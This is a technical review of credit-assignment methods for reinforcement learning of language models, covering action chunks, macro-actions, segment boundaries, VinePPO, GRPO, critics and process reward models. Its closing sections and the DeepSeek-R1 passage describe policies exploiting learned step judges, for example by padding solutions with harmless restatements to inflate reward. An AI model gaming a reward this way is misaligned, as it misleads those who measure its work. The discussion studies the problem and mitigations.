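On the hardest tasks, which involved moving four cubes, FQL's success rate was 3% with single actions, 36% with multi-step returns and 77% with chunks. Better credit assignment is only one possible reason for the improvement. The chunking agent also paused less and covered more of the space early in training, which fits Nachum and colleagues' finding about exploration. Average success fell from 67% to 61% when Li and colleagues added chunks to an algorithm that didn't keep the policy close to the data.

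On tasks with three cubes, longer chunks improved final performance only up to a length of 10 actions. With chunks of 25, the agent learned faster at first but ended up worse than with chunks of 10, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent could no longer react in time, or that such long sequences were too hard to predict. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) therefore combines a critic for long chunks with a policy that commits to only a few actions. The critic's estimate for a short chunk is the value of the best long chunk that begins with it. This keeps the fast updates and lets the agent observe its environment more often.

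### Macro-actions made of tokens

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models that learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. It groups a response's tokens into macro-actions, by default runs of fixed length, and gives every token in a group the same advantage. Only the credit becomes coarser, because the model still chooses each token separately, based on all the previous ones. It can therefore still react after every token, but it doesn't gain the exploration that comes from committing to a sequence.

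Grouping tokens into macro-actions changes the multipliers in the policy gradient in two ways. The value of a macro-action is the average of the critic's values for its tokens, which smooths out some of the critic's errors. And PPO's $\lambda$, which Chai and colleagues set to 0.95, applies once per macro-action instead of once per token. In a summary of 35 tokens, about the average for the preferred summaries in their data, the surprise at the last token counts toward the first token's multiplier with a weight of 0.17. If the summary is split into seven macro-actions of five tokens, the surprise at the last macro-action counts toward the first one's multiplier with a weight of 0.74. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving later surprises more weight, which token-level PPO could also do with a higher $\lambda$.

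PPO also applies its clipping limit to the product of the token ratios, rather than to each ratio separately. If five tokens each become 4% more likely, their combined ratio is 1.22, which exceeds the usual limit of 1.2, although each token's own ratio is well within it.

For a 2-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, macro-actions of five tokens raised the average reward from 0.84 to 1.41. Training reached the final reward of token-level PPO in about half as many updates. Human judges preferred the macro-action summaries to those from token-level PPO in 74% of 50 comparisons, but in dialogue they preferred the macro-action responses only 52% of the time. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.5% on the first attempt, up from 7.0%.

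Chai and colleagues then compared groups of 3, 5 and 10 tokens with a single group for the entire response. All four beat token-level PPO on reward, but the best length depended on the task and on the judge:

| Task and measure | Best length |
|---|---|
| Summaries, reward model | Entire response |
| Summaries, GPT-4's ratings of relevance, coherence and consistency taken together | 5 tokens |
| Dialogue, reward model | 10 tokens |

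The reward model is a weak judge here, because the policy trained to raise its scores. A summary is also short enough for the entire response to be a fairly small unit. (Groups that followed grammar did about as well as groups of fixed length.)

Chai and colleagues attribute the gains to having fewer decisions between an action and its reward, but one of their comparisons doesn't fit this explanation well. They also trained the summarizer with RLOO, which credits the entire response and replaces the critic with a comparison among four responses to the same prompt. RLOO scored 0.81, slightly below token-level PPO, whereas PPO with the entire response as one macro-action scored highest. RLOO and whole-response PPO both credit the response as a single unit, so the difference between their scores must come from something else, such as the baseline or the clipping.

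## Choosing where one segment ends and the next begins

The macro-actions in Chai and colleagues' experiments were runs of five tokens, cut without regard to their content. Boundaries matter more when a learner estimates the value at each one and credits every segment with the change in value across it. In the failed bug fix, the third call raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the seventh cut it to 10%, and the tenth cut it to zero:

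| Segments | Credit |
|---|---|
| Calls 1–7 and 8–10 | −0.4 and −0.1 |
| Calls 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 | +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1 |

Under the first division, the good third call gets blamed because its gain falls in the same segment as the seventh call's loss. The second division captures all three changes, though harmless calls still get the same credit as the decisive calls in their segments. A good boundary therefore separates points with different expected outcomes. If the expected outcome is the same at both points, the learner wastes the continuations it samples at that boundary.

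Such reversals within an attempt seem fairly common. *ForkGRPO* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes. About 8% to 38% of the segments in the models' failed attempts raised the expected reward, and between 1% and 5% of the segments in successful attempts lowered it. Some of these changes may be sampling noise.

The most direct way to place boundaries is to look for jumps in the outcome itself. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) does this with statistical models that detect abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers. But that requires outcome estimates all along the text, which is too expensive for routine training, so most methods use cheaper signs:

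| Rule | Where a segment begins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | After a set number of tokens | The value may not have changed since the last boundary |
| Line breaks | At each new line | One line can contain several decisions and the next none |
| Low probability | After a set number of unlikely tokens | An unlikely choice may not affect the outcome |
| Entropy | Where the next token is hard to predict | The alternatives may all lead to the same outcome |
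| Learned from data | Where a recurring behavior starts | What recurs may not be what earns the reward |

### Why likely tokens can't change much

A short calculation justifies the use of probabilities. Suppose the policy picks a token that had probability $p$. The value before the choice is the average over all the tokens it could have picked, so

$$V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}} = (1-p)\,(V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{other}})$$

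where $V_{\text{other}}$ is the average value after the alternatives. If the reward is 0 or 1, the change can't exceed $1-p$. A token with a probability of 98% changes the chance of success by at most 2 percentage points, while one with a probability of 30% can change it by up to 70.

The same limit applies to a run of tokens, with $p$ as the probability of the complete run. Thirty tokens at 98% each have a joint probability of 55%, so together they could change the chance of success by up to 45 points. A rule based on single unlikely tokens would miss such a gradual change.

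Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability before it picks a token. If it puts 98% on one token and happens to pick another, the entropy is low but the chosen token is very unlikely. A rule based on probability would place a boundary at that token, but a rule based on entropy would not. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) treats this as a drawback of probabilities, because they don't distinguish rare picks from uncertain decisions. Entropy also worked better when the paper used each signal to weight the credit of single tokens. But that experiment didn't test segment boundaries, and an attempt can go wrong at just such an unlikely token.

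### Segment Policy Optimization

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places boundaries by counting cutpoints, which are tokens the model gave a probability below 90%. For a given number of segments, it uses the division with the smallest sum of squared cutpoint counts per segment, which spreads the cutpoints evenly. With twelve cutpoints and three segments, four in each gives a sum of 48, while ten, one and one gives 102. In most of the paper's experiments, a segment ends after every five cutpoints.

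The method estimates the value at each boundary from nine sampled continuations. The advantage of segment $k$, $\hat A_k$, is the change in value from the start of the segment to its end.

The last component is a probability mask. Since the cutpoints probably caused most of the change in value, only they receive the segment's advantage. Apart from a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the method maximizes

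$$\frac{1}{\sum_t M_t}\sum_{k}\sum_{t \in \text{segment } k} M_t\,\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_k\big)$$

where $M_t$ is 1 at cutpoints and 0 elsewhere, and $\rho_t$ is PPO's probability ratio.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the cutpoints with a word problem about selling 600 pine trees and 24 maple trees. The model calculates the value of the maples with 600 trees instead of 24, and the digit 6 is a cutpoint. On the next line it makes the opposite mistake and counts 24 pines, but that line has no cutpoints. The second mistake follows almost automatically from the first. Splitting at line breaks, as VinePPO does, would still sample continuations for that line, although the attempt had probably already failed.

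**Sampling in a tree.** This kind of sampling, which Guo and colleagues call chain-based, uses the extra continuations only to estimate values and then discards them, which takes too much computation for long responses. The alternative is a tree, in which the policy writes six beginnings of equal length, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, giving 216 complete attempts. The value of a branch is the average value of the branches that grow from it, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings. Every branch can serve as training data. The first two layers take only 42 segments of text, compared with 432 if the policy wrote all 216 attempts separately.

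Early branches also get the best estimates, since 36 attempts contribute to each branch in the first layer but only six to each in the second. The tree uses fixed-length segments so that siblings are comparable. For long responses, Guo and colleagues set this length to 600 tokens, and they think a segment that long probably contains at least one uncertain token.

### How much the segments contribute

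Guo and colleagues tested chain sampling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. Ending a segment after every two cutpoints worked slightly better than ending one after every five, while ending one after every 100 worked much worse. With an interval of five, responses had fewer than three segments on average, so an interval of 100 amounts to crediting nearly every response as a whole. They infer that assigning credit to every token would add little, but two cutpoints was the shortest interval they tried.

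They also compared three ways of placing the boundaries. Five-cutpoint segments beat both line breaks and three fixed-length segments, despite requiring the fewest continuations. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method matched VinePPO with far fewer boundaries.

The mask complicates the comparison with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K:

| | Credit to all tokens | Credit to cutpoints only |
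|---|---|---|
| One advantage per response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| One advantage per segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segments add 9.3 points to GRPO's score without the mask but only 3.1 with it. The mask alone therefore adds 7.9 of the 11 points that separate the full method from GRPO, even though it provides no information about which part of the response was good. It also requires no extra continuations.

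Guo and colleagues suspect that the mask reduces overfitting. In their GRPO run, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy stalled and the responses became less varied. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only some of the tokens in its successful attempts. When trained on only low-entropy tokens, the model took 5.5 times as many additional steps to reach the accuracy it achieved with high-entropy tokens, and its answers became less varied. So part of what looks like better credit assignment may come from no longer reinforcing what the model already does with near certainty.

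On longer reasoning, the gain from the tree depends strongly on how much the model may write. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit that rose from about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, then tested it on 500 competition problems:

| Limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
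| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

When the model can use many tokens, the advantage over GRPO almost disappears. Training with the tree seems mainly to have helped the model reach its answers in fewer tokens, as Guo and colleagues also suggest.

On GSM8K, trees with four branches at each point led early in training, and trees with eight overtook them later, although the differences were small. In the same amount of time, small trees cover more problems, while large ones give more accurate values. All the trees had three layers, so the reversal comes from the number of samples, not the number of segments. In the run with the larger model, Guo and colleagues reduced the segment size from ten cutpoints to five, and accuracy kept improving. But they started with ten to save computation and didn't report a run that stayed at ten for comparison.

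### Uncertainty without consequences

A cutpoint marks a place where the policy could have written something else, but the alternative might not have made a difference. If the policy is equally likely to continue with "so" or "therefore", the entropy is one bit, the same as for an even choice between two methods of solving the problem.

He and colleagues express this as an inequality. If $I(a_t; R \mid s_t)$ is the information that the next token provides about the final reward, and $H(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the entropy of that token, then

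$$I(a_t; R \mid s_t) \le H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The average contribution can therefore be large only when entropy is high, though it can still be small then. For "so" and "therefore", the left side is nearly zero.

Uncertain tokens in a failed attempt may also mark the confusion that follows a mistake rather than the mistake itself. *ACPO* (2026) pairs correct and incorrect attempts at the same competition problems and aligns them at the first real error. Entropy was similar in both before that point, then rose in the incorrect attempts.

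Methods therefore differ in which tokens they blame for a failure. *ACPO* assigns more blame to confident tokens, while He and colleagues assign more to uncertain ones. *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) also blames uncertain tokens, but mainly those where the policy stayed close to a reference model, on the theory that the policy should have tried something different there.

A model may be able to find the mistake itself. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model identifies the faulty step in a failed attempt and writes several new continuations from there. This worked better than both restarting from random steps and GRPO. The method relies on the model recognizing its own errors, but it puts the extra samples where the outcome probably changed.

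### GEAR: boundaries from a look at the answer

*GEAR* uses the reference solution to decide which departures matter. As in on-policy distillation, a teacher assigns a probability to each of the student's tokens, but here the teacher is the same model as the student and is also given the reference solution. The divergence at a token is the student's log-probability for it minus the teacher's.

GEAR rescales the divergences to lie between 0 and 1 within each attempt. A segment starts where the rescaled divergence exceeds 0.1 and ends at the first token whose entropy is more than 1.5 times the entropy at the start. Every token in the segment gets the first token's divergence, because a mistake often produces a high divergence only where it begins. After the student has made the mistake, the teacher also assigns high probability to the next words. Tokens outside these segments keep their own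 values.

The method then multiplies the GRPO advantage by a weight that depends on the rescaled divergence $k_t$, whether or not that divergence is shared. The weight is $1.1 - 0.2k_t$ in attempts with a positive advantage and $0.9 + 0.2k_t$ in those with a negative one, so departures from the teacher get less credit for a success and more blame for a failure. Because the weight only ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, even the best decision in a failed attempt with an advantage of −1 still gets about −0.9, whereas Segment Policy Optimization could give it positive credit.

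Considering how small these adjustments are, the reported gains are large. On ToolSandbox, a test of using several tools, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.7% with GEAR and 38.3% with GRPO. The following ablations used a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of math problems:

| Variant | Test set | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.6% | 83.6% |
| GEAR | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| No segments, a separate weight for each token | 68.3% | 84.4% |
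| Segments last until the next large divergence | 69.1% | 84.5% |
| Boundaries from entropy alone | 68.5% | 85.6% |
| Boundaries at tool calls | 68.2% | 84.0% |
| Segments end at 1.7 times the initial entropy | 69.3% | 85.1% |
| Weights from 0.7 to 1.3 | 72.4% | 86.4% |

Tripling the range of the weights lowered the test set score by 1.5 points, and any change to the boundaries lowered it more. Taken at face value, these results mean that the choice of unit matters much more than the strength of the adjustment. Splitting at tool calls, the most obvious boundaries for an agent, performed worst.

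Still, it is odd that raising one threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 removes nearly three quarters of the gain. Either the method needs careful tuning for each task, or some of the differences are due to chance, and we can't tell which from a single score per variant.

Divergence from the teacher doesn't always mean that the expected outcome has changed. The most frequent high-divergence tokens were words such as "so", "but" and "therefore", which often introduce a new line of reasoning but can also reflect a difference in style. A student that finds its own valid approach may diverge as much as one that makes a mistake. The method also requires a reference solution, which many tasks don't have.

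### Segments for human preferences

When people judge responses by preference, there is usually no correct answer to compare with. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to score segments, although the human raters only chose between complete responses. A new segment starts wherever the language model's entropy exceeds 1.75, on the assumption that tokens within a phrase are easier to predict than the first token of the next phrase. The reward model is trained to give the preferred response a higher average segment score.

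Yin and colleagues then trained three language models with PPO and compared units of reward. The table gives win rates in percent on two tests with AI judges, first AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and then Arena-Hard:

| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |
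| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |

Segments did best in every comparison, and single tokens beat whole responses in all but one. Yin and colleagues attribute the weakness of tokens to their lack of meaning. A token can be a fragment of a word, and the reward model has to score it without the text that follows. In one of their examples, a response repeats the same sentence several times. The segment model gave the repetitions low scores, while the token model still rewarded some of the words in them.

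The length of a segment matters, as well as where it begins and ends. Entropy thresholds between 1.75 and 2.25, which produced segments averaging about 10 to 22 tokens, worked much better than a threshold of 1.5, which produced shorter segments.

How the method processes segment scores matters even more than the choice of unit. Scores tend to differ between the beginning and the end of a response, so Yin and colleagues normalize each one by its position. Without normalization, the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, below the 27.1% for whole responses. Dividing a segment's score evenly among its tokens also worked better on that test than giving each token the full score (26.3%) or assigning it all to one token (26.0%). On Arena-Hard, however, assigning it all to one token did best, at 39.1%, though with longer responses. A comparison of units can therefore depend on details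 that have little to do with the units.

### Finding segments by compression

Outside language, a learner often has recorded behavior but neither rewards nor token probabilities to place boundaries with. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, look for segments that recur across many recordings and turn them into options. Their test is a grid in which an agent has to pick up objects in a given order. The data are 2,000 demonstrations with three objects each, and they don't include the list of objects to collect. The method, called LOVE, works as follows:

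1. A neural network reads a demonstration and decides at each step whether a new skill begins, and if so which one from a fixed set.
2. A second network has to reproduce the demonstrated actions from the current state and the current skill.
3. Training minimizes the number of bits needed to write down the sequence of skills, as long as the reproduction stays accurate enough.
4. The agent drops the skills that the demonstrations hardly use and adds the others to its ordinary actions when it learns a new task.

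The number of bits in the third step is the average number of skills per demonstration, $n_s$, times the entropy of the skills:

$$L = n_s\,H(z)$$

Suppose a demonstration has 16 steps, the agent has five basic actions, and there are ten kinds of objects, all equally common:

| Skills | Skills per demonstration | Bits per skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each basic action | 16 | 2.3 | 37 |
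| One for each kind of object | 3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| One for each sequence of three objects | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A single skill for everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The single skill takes no bits, but it can't reproduce the demonstrations because it doesn't encode which object comes next. Having a skill for each sequence takes no more bits than having one for each object, but it would require a thousand skills. The bit count doesn't include the size of the skill set, so only the fixed number of skills rules out having one for each sequence. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they minimize the length of the message but not that of the model.

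In the experiment, LOVE learned skills for walking to an object and picking it up. It found 94% of the true boundaries, and 90% of the boundaries it placed were correct. Two methods trained only to reproduce the demonstrations started a new skill at practically every step, so they found nearly all the true boundaries, but only 19% of the ones they placed were correct. On a new task with five objects and a single reward at the end, LOVE was the only method that achieved high returns.

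*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) derives the same objective from a measure of how far the solutions to a task can be compressed. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) also compresses the sequence of skills into a grammar, so that skills can contain other skills. For language model agents, *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) makes compression part of the training signal for successful attempts.

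These methods find behavior that recurs, whether or not it changes the expected outcome. In Jiang and colleagues' grid, the recurring behavior does change the expected outcome, because every task consists of picking up objects and the demonstrations take the shortest routes. If all the demonstrators had made the same detour, the method would have compressed it just as well.

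## From whole responses to single tokens in language model reasoning

Dividing a response into segments is worthwhile only if the more precise credit improves learning enough to justify the estimates it requires. Many developers of language models have decided that it doesn't, and give every token of a response the same credit.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for assigning credit to whole responses when training on human preferences, where a reward model scores each complete response. They reasoned that a randomly initialized policy needs the lower variance PPO's critic provides, but a pretrained language model doesn't, because it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens had more than 90%.

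A choice between two tokens shows why this limits the noise. If the policy picks one of them with probability $p$ and the parameter is the log-odds, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.02 when $p$ is 98%. The noise from a shared reward is proportional to this variance, so a response with five even choices and 50 choices at 98% is about as noisy as one with nine even choices.

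Ahmadian and colleagues first trained PPO with four values of $\lambda$. The reward rose with $\lambda$ and was highest at 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline and causes no bias. They then compared several methods by how often GPT-4 preferred their responses to reference responses:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
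| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The vanilla policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, so it still uses a learned prediction at every token. REINFORCE instead subtracts a running average of past rewards, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Replacing the learned predictions with a single running average did not hurt performance, which is the best evidence here that the critic was unnecessary.

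Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that a response is a single action, because text generation is deterministic once the model has chosen its tokens and only the complete response earns a reward. But Ren, Yang and colleagues proved that describing a response as one action leaves the policy gradient unchanged. The methods in the table differ in their baselines, clipping and number of samples, so those differences must account for the results. Response length may also explain the widest gap. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, and a judge looking for helpful answers might well prefer the longer ones.

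All of these responses were short. A reasoning trace can be several hundred times longer and contain far more uncertain choices, so low noise per token doesn't guarantee low noise overall.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its objections to process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) showed that coarse credit also works for long reasoning. DeepSeek-AI trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer and the required format. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later 65,536. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or 5.3 million responses. With that many samples, a learner can average out a lot of noise. The report has no matching run with finer credit, so we can't tell whether finer credit would have needed fewer responses.

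DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models, which score intermediate steps, and reports three difficulties. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the policy learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes more resources and complicates training. The company adds that these failures don't prove the approach can't work.

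The last objection applies to any learned judge, however coarse its scores, so DeepSeek-AI also avoided neural reward models for complete answers to reasoning problems. A method could avoid both this problem and the problem of labeling steps by generating completions from many points within a response and checking only their final answers.

### VinePPO: sampling instead of a critic

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, estimate the value of a partial response by feeding it back into the model and averaging the results of $K = 9$ continuations. They do this at every step boundary, dividing responses into steps mostly at line breaks and punctuation. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, the change in value from the start of the step to its end. The method uses the extra continuations only to estimate values and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged.

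In one example, the model must find $g(4)$ given that $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$. It should solve for the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ equal 4, but its second step sets $x$ to 4. That step gets an advantage of −0.6 and the others get 0. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contains a mistake or an insight. Sampling error could produce such numbers. If the true chance of success is 80% before and after a step, the measured advantage has a standard error of 0.19.

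Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and every method trained on 64 responses per problem. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in all four combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO reached 42.8% with the larger model. At the same accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO was also more accurate on new ones. Part of this benefit may resemble that of Guo and colleagues' probability mask, because steps with an advantage of zero drop out of the loss, so training doesn't reinforce them.

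To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value at each boundary from 256 continuations. PPO's critic rarely came within 0.05 of the true value at first, but eventually did so 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. VinePPO averages nine results, so its estimate is always a multiple of 1/9 and can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Its high accuracy therefore implies that the outcome was already nearly settled at most boundaries. This fits the team's finding that most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

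Given five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, so it looked well trained by the usual measure. A critic can do well on that measure by recognizing which problems are easy, without detecting which step went wrong. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a response, whereas VinePPO's shrank as the continuations became more predictable.

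Kazemnejad and colleagues emphasize the critic's bias, but they ran PPO with $\lambda = 1$, the best setting they found, where the critic's errors add noise but not bias. VinePPO's gain over PPO probably came mostly from lower variance, since it averages the outcomes of nine completions instead of relying on one.

Sampling made VinePPO's updates slower than PPO's. With the larger model, an update took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, and with the smaller model it took almost five times as long as PPO's. But with the larger model, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time. For the smaller model, the paper reports nine times fewer updates and three times less time, although its average update times imply a speedup closer to two. VinePPO also needs no critic, which takes 112 gigabytes of memory at 7 billion parameters. Reducing $K$ to 3 or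 1 made each update faster but slowed learning overall.

The continuations also rest on the assumption that feeding a text back into a model restores the exact internal state in which the model first wrote it. Zhang points out that it may not. Two branches that should be identical can then differ slightly, which adds noise that the estimate doesn't account for.

### A better critic, or one that sees only the question

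VinePPO's results can be read as a reason either to fix the critic or to stop using it to evaluate unfinished reasoning. Two methods from 2026 take these opposite approaches.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, found that PPO's critic could tell correct from incorrect responses only near the end. Their method therefore trains a critic to predict success from the problem alone, and gives every token the same advantage:

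$$A = R - \hat V(\text{problem})$$

If SPPO's critic predicts an 80% chance of success, a correct response gets an advantage of +0.2 and an incorrect one gets −0.8. GRPO estimates the chance of success by sampling several responses to each problem, while SPPO needs only one response.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | PPO | GRPO, eight responses | SPPO, one response |
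|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.0% | 44.1% | 47.1% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 52.5% | 56.4% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

SPPO's leads over GRPO are under one percentage point, but the paper reports that it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter critic with one of 1.5 billion raised the score slightly, to 58.6%, and cut memory use by 12.8%. Estimating how hard a problem is seems to require a much smaller model than solving it. SPPO assigns credit as coarsely as possible, so its gain in speed comes from a baseline that takes less compute.

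Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept credit for each token in *TPPO* but changed how the critic forms its predictions. They sampled 128 continuations at nine points in each response to check whether an ordinary critic's predictions moved in the same direction as the chance of success. They did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% later, about as often as random guessing would. In one response, the false claim that an equation has only the solution $x = 0$ lowered the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by 4.

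TPPO uses Bayes' rule, which determines how a probability should change after new evidence. Each token is evidence about whether the response will succeed:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}$$

If the chance of success is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. A token twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones raises the odds to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. If the next token is three times as common in failures, the odds fall to 2 to 3, a 40% chance. An ordinary critic predicts each of these probabilities separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It trains only on final results and needs no extra continuations.

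Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose considerably:

| Policy | Responses per problem | PPO | GRPO | SPPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4% | – | 37.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0% | – | 55.4% | 64.1% |

The gains are surprisingly large, given that the new critic still wasn't good at following single changes. In a test with a fixed policy, it predicted their direction correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. But at $\lambda = 1$ the multiplier is the final reward minus the current prediction, so a critic can help by getting the overall level right even if it often misjudges the next change. TPPO's predictions were closer to the sampled values throughout the response.

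The new critic also gave advantages the correct sign more often, by 15 to 20 percentage points in the later checkpoints. This may partly be a side effect of keeping predictions between 0 and 1. With that limit, every token of a correct response gets a positive advantage before normalization, while an ordinary critic can predict 1.1 and give a token in a correct response a negative advantage. Limiting an ordinary critic this way helped in the TPPO experiments, though less than the full method. In the SPPO experiments, an ordinary critic with the same change of loss still collapsed, so these comparisons depend on details of the training setup.

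### Judges for single steps

A critic predicts whether the policy will succeed, while a process reward model scores individual steps, often by whether they are correct. These step scores can give the policy useful feedback even when it never reaches the right answer.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using grade-school math problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many wrong answers as feedback on steps, and required less labeling. But to avoid correct answers with faulty steps, they needed either human feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best result, to 3.4%. The case for process rewards therefore depends partly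 on whether a developer cares how the model reached its answer.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems and trained a reward model on them. A fixed model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, 500 in some tests and 1,860 in the main one, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The chosen solutions were correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when the reward model was trained on final answers. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, although the result is often cited in favor of process rewards there.

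A judge's mistakes do less harm in selection than in training. Picking the best of 500 solutions can make any particular solution at most 500 times as likely as it is in a single attempt. If the judge overrates a strange kind of solution that the generator writes once in a million attempts, selection will return it at most once in 2,000 selections. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Once the policy has produced such a solution, each update can make it more common until the policy writes almost nothing else.

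Human labels are also expensive. Zhang describes *Math-Shepherd* (2024), which creates step labels automatically by sampling continuations from each step and marking the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. These labels estimate the chance of success, as VinePPO's samples do, but a separate model then learns to predict them. Using that model during training takes less compute than sampling again, but it brings back the risk of wrong predictions for responses the policy writes after it has changed.

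### How a policy exploits a step judge

The simplest exploit is to add steps. Suppose a judge scores each step between 0 and 1, and the policy maximizes the sum. Five useful steps at 0.9 earn 4.5 points. Adding ten harmless restatements at 0.95 raises the total to 14, although the solution is no better. An error with a score of 0.1 hardly matters among so many good scores.

*PURE* (2025), which Zhang also discusses, therefore values a state by the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum of their scores. Padding can't raise the minimum, and a single bad step lowers it to 0.1 regardless of how many good steps there are. The policy can still gain reward from a bad step if the judge scores it highly.

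Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, try to make the judge more reliable. They ask a general-purpose language model to read a complete response and list the steps that contain errors, such as faulty calculations or logic. The judge doesn't have to predict whether the policy will succeed. It critiques each response four times, and a step counts as wrong if at least half of the critiques flag it, or all of them in a stricter version.

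The reward for a token then combines the final result $r$, which is 1 or 0, with a penalty for tokens in wrong steps:

$$R_t = 2r - \mathbb{1}[\text{token } t \text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

Tokens in correct steps receive a reward of 2 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Tokens in wrong steps receive 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. A wrong step in a successful response therefore receives more than a correct step in a failed one, so the checkable final answer outweighs the judge's assessment of the step.

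Without this ranking, the policy exploited the process reward. When the penalty was too large, responses grew longer and the average reward per token rose, while accuracy on final answers fell. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the policy writing long series of simple, correct steps. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 25.4% with a penalty of 0.1, 25.9% with 1, 25.2% with 2 and 23.2% with 5.

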